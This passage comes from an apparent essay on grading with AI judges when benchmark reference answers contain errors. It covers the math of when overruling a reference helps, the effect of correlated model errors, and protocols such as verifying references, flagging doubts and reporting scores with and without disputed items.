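Instructions can also be a reason to reject the reference. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes an error in RuleArena Tax, a set of tax calculations. The instructions to the model say that one line of the form can't fall below zero, but the program that produced the final reference answers ignored this limit. When the researchers restored it, 27 of the 300 reference answers changed. If the other 273 are right, a model that follows the instructions perfectly can score only 91% against the original answers. A judge that follows those answers will penalise models for following the task's instructions.

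Lee and colleagues suggest training judges to treat the reference as the authority, using examples where the required verdict contradicts the judge's own knowledge. They haven't tested this. The training might make verdicts more consistent, but judges would then follow false references as closely as GPT-5 did.

### When overruling pays

Let e be the chance that the reference is wrong and p the chance that the judge's own answer is right. If their errors are independent, each question falls into one of four groups:

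| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | (1 − e) · p | (1 − e) · (1 − p) |
| Reference wrong | e · p | e · (1 − p) |

The choice between them matters most when exactly one is right. In those cases, the chance that it is the judge is:

chance = e · p / [e · p + (1 − e) · (1 − p)]

This is above one half when e · p is larger than (1 − e) · (1 − p). Multiplying out the right-hand side gives 1 − e − p + e · p, and the condition simplifies to:

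p > 1 − e

The judge should therefore overrule the reference only if it is right more often than the key is.

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time and 5% of the reference answers are wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, the judge alone would be right on 45 and the reference alone on 95, so the judge would be right in about 32% of these 140 conflicts. If it always overruled the reference, it would correct 45 errors and introduce 95 new ones.

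If 30% of the reference answers are wrong, the same judge is right and the reference wrong on 270 questions, while the reverse is true on 70. The judge is now right in about 79% of these conflicts, so overruling the reference makes its grading more accurate.

In practice, a judge can detect only that its answer differs from the reference. Both answers may be wrong in different ways, which happens on at most five of the 1,000 questions in the first case and 30 in the second. Using the judge's own answer instead of the reference gains nothing on those questions.

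### Shared errors

Judges and references often fail on the same hard questions. This changes how often the judge is right when the two conflict, but it doesn't move the threshold, because a question that both get wrong counts equally against both. Suppose the reference is wrong on 5% of the 1,000 questions and the judge on 10%, with both wrong on 40 questions. The reference is then wrong alone on ten questions and the judge on 60, so the judge is right in 14% of the conflicts instead of 32%.

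Shared errors also limit how many wrong references a judge can correct by overruling them. If 300 of 1,000 references are wrong and the judge also fails on 80 of those questions, it can correct at most 220, compared with 270 if errors were independent. When the judge makes exactly the same mistake as the reference, the two answers match and there is no conflict to detect.

A judge might feel safer overruling the reference when the candidate agrees with it. How much that agreement is worth depends on how often models make the same mistake. Return to the key with 5% errors and independent judge errors, and suppose the candidate is right 60% of the time. If a wrong candidate repeats the judge's mistake only 10% of the time, agreement between them raises the judge's chance of being right from 32% to 88%:

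0.045 × 0.6 / (0.045 × 0.6 + 0.095 × 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.88

If a wrong candidate repeats the judge's mistake 87% of the time, the chance rises only to 45%, so following the reference is still the better choice. The 87% comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option that often on average. The overlap may be smaller for free-text answers, which can be wrong in more ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, so a stronger judge won't necessarily solve this problem.

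Polling several judges helps less than their number suggests. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its panel of nine carried as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would produce less than one such case. Some of those 51 labels may be wrong, which would make the judges' errors look more similar than they are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agree.

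### Difficulty and the problem of estimating p

Applying the rule to a whole benchmark can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 2% wrong references and a judge that is right 99% of the time. The other half are hard, with 28% wrong references and a judge that is right 60% of the time. On average, the references are right 85% of the time and the judge 79.5%, so under the rule the judge should follow the references. But when the two conflict, the judge is right 67% of the time on the easy half, where it should overrule the reference, and only 37% of the time on the hard half.

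A developer also can't estimate p by scoring the judge against the key in question. If a judge is right 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated to those in a key with 30% errors, it will agree with the key on only about 63% of questions, so its measured accuracy will fall below the 70% threshold. To estimate p, the developer needs answers that someone has checked against the facts.

Few judges are likely to pass the test on the benchmarks discussed so far. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam found expert disagreement on 15.4% of a sample. If all of those references were wrong, a judge would need to be right on more than 84.6% of the questions to pass. The best model that Zhai and colleagues tested reached 48.2% on the revised exam, though newer models may come closer. On the older benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, about 0.8% of references were clearly wrong, so a judge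 would need to be right on more than 99% of the questions.

Overruling the reference still makes sense in some cases. In the Omni-MATH problem about pairs (m, n), two lines of arithmetic show that the reference is incomplete. The judge's chance of being right about a claim like that is close to 100%, whatever its average accuracy on olympiad problems. A prompt could allow the judge to overrule the reference only when it can give a similarly short check. No published experiment appears to have tested such a prompt.

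### Ways to avoid the choice

Benchmark makers can use several grading protocols to reduce these conflicts or to handle them outside the verdict.

| Protocol | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Verify references before use | Removes errors before any judge sees them | Expert time; some references remain uncertain |
| Judge solves the question first | Gives the judge an answer that the reference hasn't influenced | An extra model call; little help on questions the judge can't solve |
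| Match verdict with a separate flag | Keeps scores comparable and records doubts | Doesn't correct the score |
| Human review of flagged items | Corrects the key where a flag is right | Time spent on false alarms; misses errors that nobody flags |
| Scores with and without disputed items | Shows how far a result depends on doubtful references | Two scores to interpret; someone must decide what counts as disputed |

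#### Verifying references first

The strongest evidence is for verifying references. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small judge, agreed more with human graders when given good references than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given model-written ones. Model-written references that had been verified worked almost as well as human-written ones.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) shows how a team can check reference answers while writing a benchmark. Contributors had to write out a solution to each question, and in several cases this exposed a mistake in their own answer. All contributors could then see every question with the models' answers, a language model reviewed each submission, and contributors rechecked their own questions if no model had solved them. This last check misses a wrong reference if any model makes the same error.

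Zhai and colleagues accepted a question only on positive evidence, because a flawed question biases the comparison between models, while leaving out a sound one mostly makes the benchmark smaller. They also did not treat agreement among models as proof, and their repair prompts let a model leave the answer blank instead of guessing. Even so, more than a quarter of the questions remained uncertain. Verification can also miss errors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) cites SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks in which problems turned up after human annotators had filtered them.

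#### Solving the question before seeing the reference

Lin and colleagues publish a prompt that asks the judge to solve the question independently, then compare its answer with both the reference and the candidate. But the reference is already in the prompt, so it can influence the judge's solution. The prompt also includes no instruction for cases where the judge's answer and the reference differ. A stricter version would ask for the solution in a separate call before showing the judge the reference. This would take one extra call per question, however many candidates the judge grades.

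*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested a related idea on tool calls, in which an AI system fills in values such as a date or an account number for another program to use. Its method, DEREF, works out the right value from the full history of the task before seeing the candidate, then gives it to the judge as a reference. With this reference, all six judges scored correct values above wrong ones more reliably on three benchmarks. But the reference could make judges reject a different value that was also correct.

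DEREF creates a reference where the judge had none, so its experiment doesn't show whether solving the problem first protects a judge from a false reference. The closest evidence comes from question answering, where Jeripity Venkata found that GPT-5.5 adopted a false answer somewhat less often after first giving its own. No one seems to have tested solving first in grading with known false references.

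#### Separating the verdict from the doubt

With a separate flag, the verdict follows one standard for every model, and the doubt is still on record.

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded mathematical proofs, human graders mark each proof correct or incorrect and can separately report a fault in the problem or the reference solution. After grading, *AutoVerifier* (2026) manually reviewed 80 cases in which its AI judge disagreed with the benchmark's labels and sorted them into judge errors, ambiguous references, questions with several valid answers, and likely errors in the reference or label. It kept the original labels for the scores.

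It is less clear that an AI judge would use the extra field. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that had to decide whether evidence supported a claim and could answer "conflicting" when it pointed both ways. The judges chose this option less often than it appeared in the benchmark's labels. People had trouble with such cases too. When two readers applied the same rubric, one picked out three claims and the other picked out two different ones. A flag for wrong references may be easier to define, but no experiment seems to have measured how often judges would raise it for references known to be false.

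#### Human review of flagged items

The amount of work review takes depends on what share of the flagged questions contain errors, and that share differed widely between two 2026 benchmarks. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), which covers the Islamic scholarly tradition, used a trial run of models to select 462 suspect questions. Experts reviewed them all and corrected 112 (24%), changing the reference answer in 78.

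*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long real conversations, used a model that had played no part in creating the data to check all 1,533 entries. People then confirmed 34 of 40 flagged entries and found no fault in 50 unflagged ones, though the true error rate among unflagged entries could still be as high as about 6%. Most of the errors were in the written reasons accompanying the references; only seven reference replies were wrong. Correcting two mistakes in the wording of the instruction removed more than 600 serious flags.

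Reviewing references can also introduce bias. If people check only the references that strong models contradict, their corrections will mostly raise those models' scores, and errors that the models repeat will stay in the key. Checking a random sample of unflagged items, as *RealCompanion* does, gives a rough estimate of how many errors remain.

#### Reporting two scores

Sometimes reviewers can tell that something is wrong but not what the answer should be. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* found a legal problem that sets a $4,450 limit on the property a debtor can protect from creditors, while the final reference answer lets the debtor protect $8,200. At least one figure must be wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. The benchmark's makers could mark such a question as disputed and report scores with and without it.

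Suppose the reference answers to eight of 100 questions are disputed. Model A matches two of the disputed references and 70 of the others, while Model B matches six of the disputed references and 68 of the others. Model B leads by 74% to 72% on the full set, but Model A leads by 76.1% to 73.9% when the disputed questions are excluded. The ranking depends on whether those eight questions are counted, so neither result is enough to establish which model is better.

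Zhai and colleagues similarly published scores for both the original and the revised exam, although they replaced faulty references and kept the uncertain questions. If developers could choose which questions to dispute after seeing the results, they could remove the ones their own model failed. The rule for disputing a question therefore needs to be set before anyone sees the scores, and the same questions have to be left out for every model.
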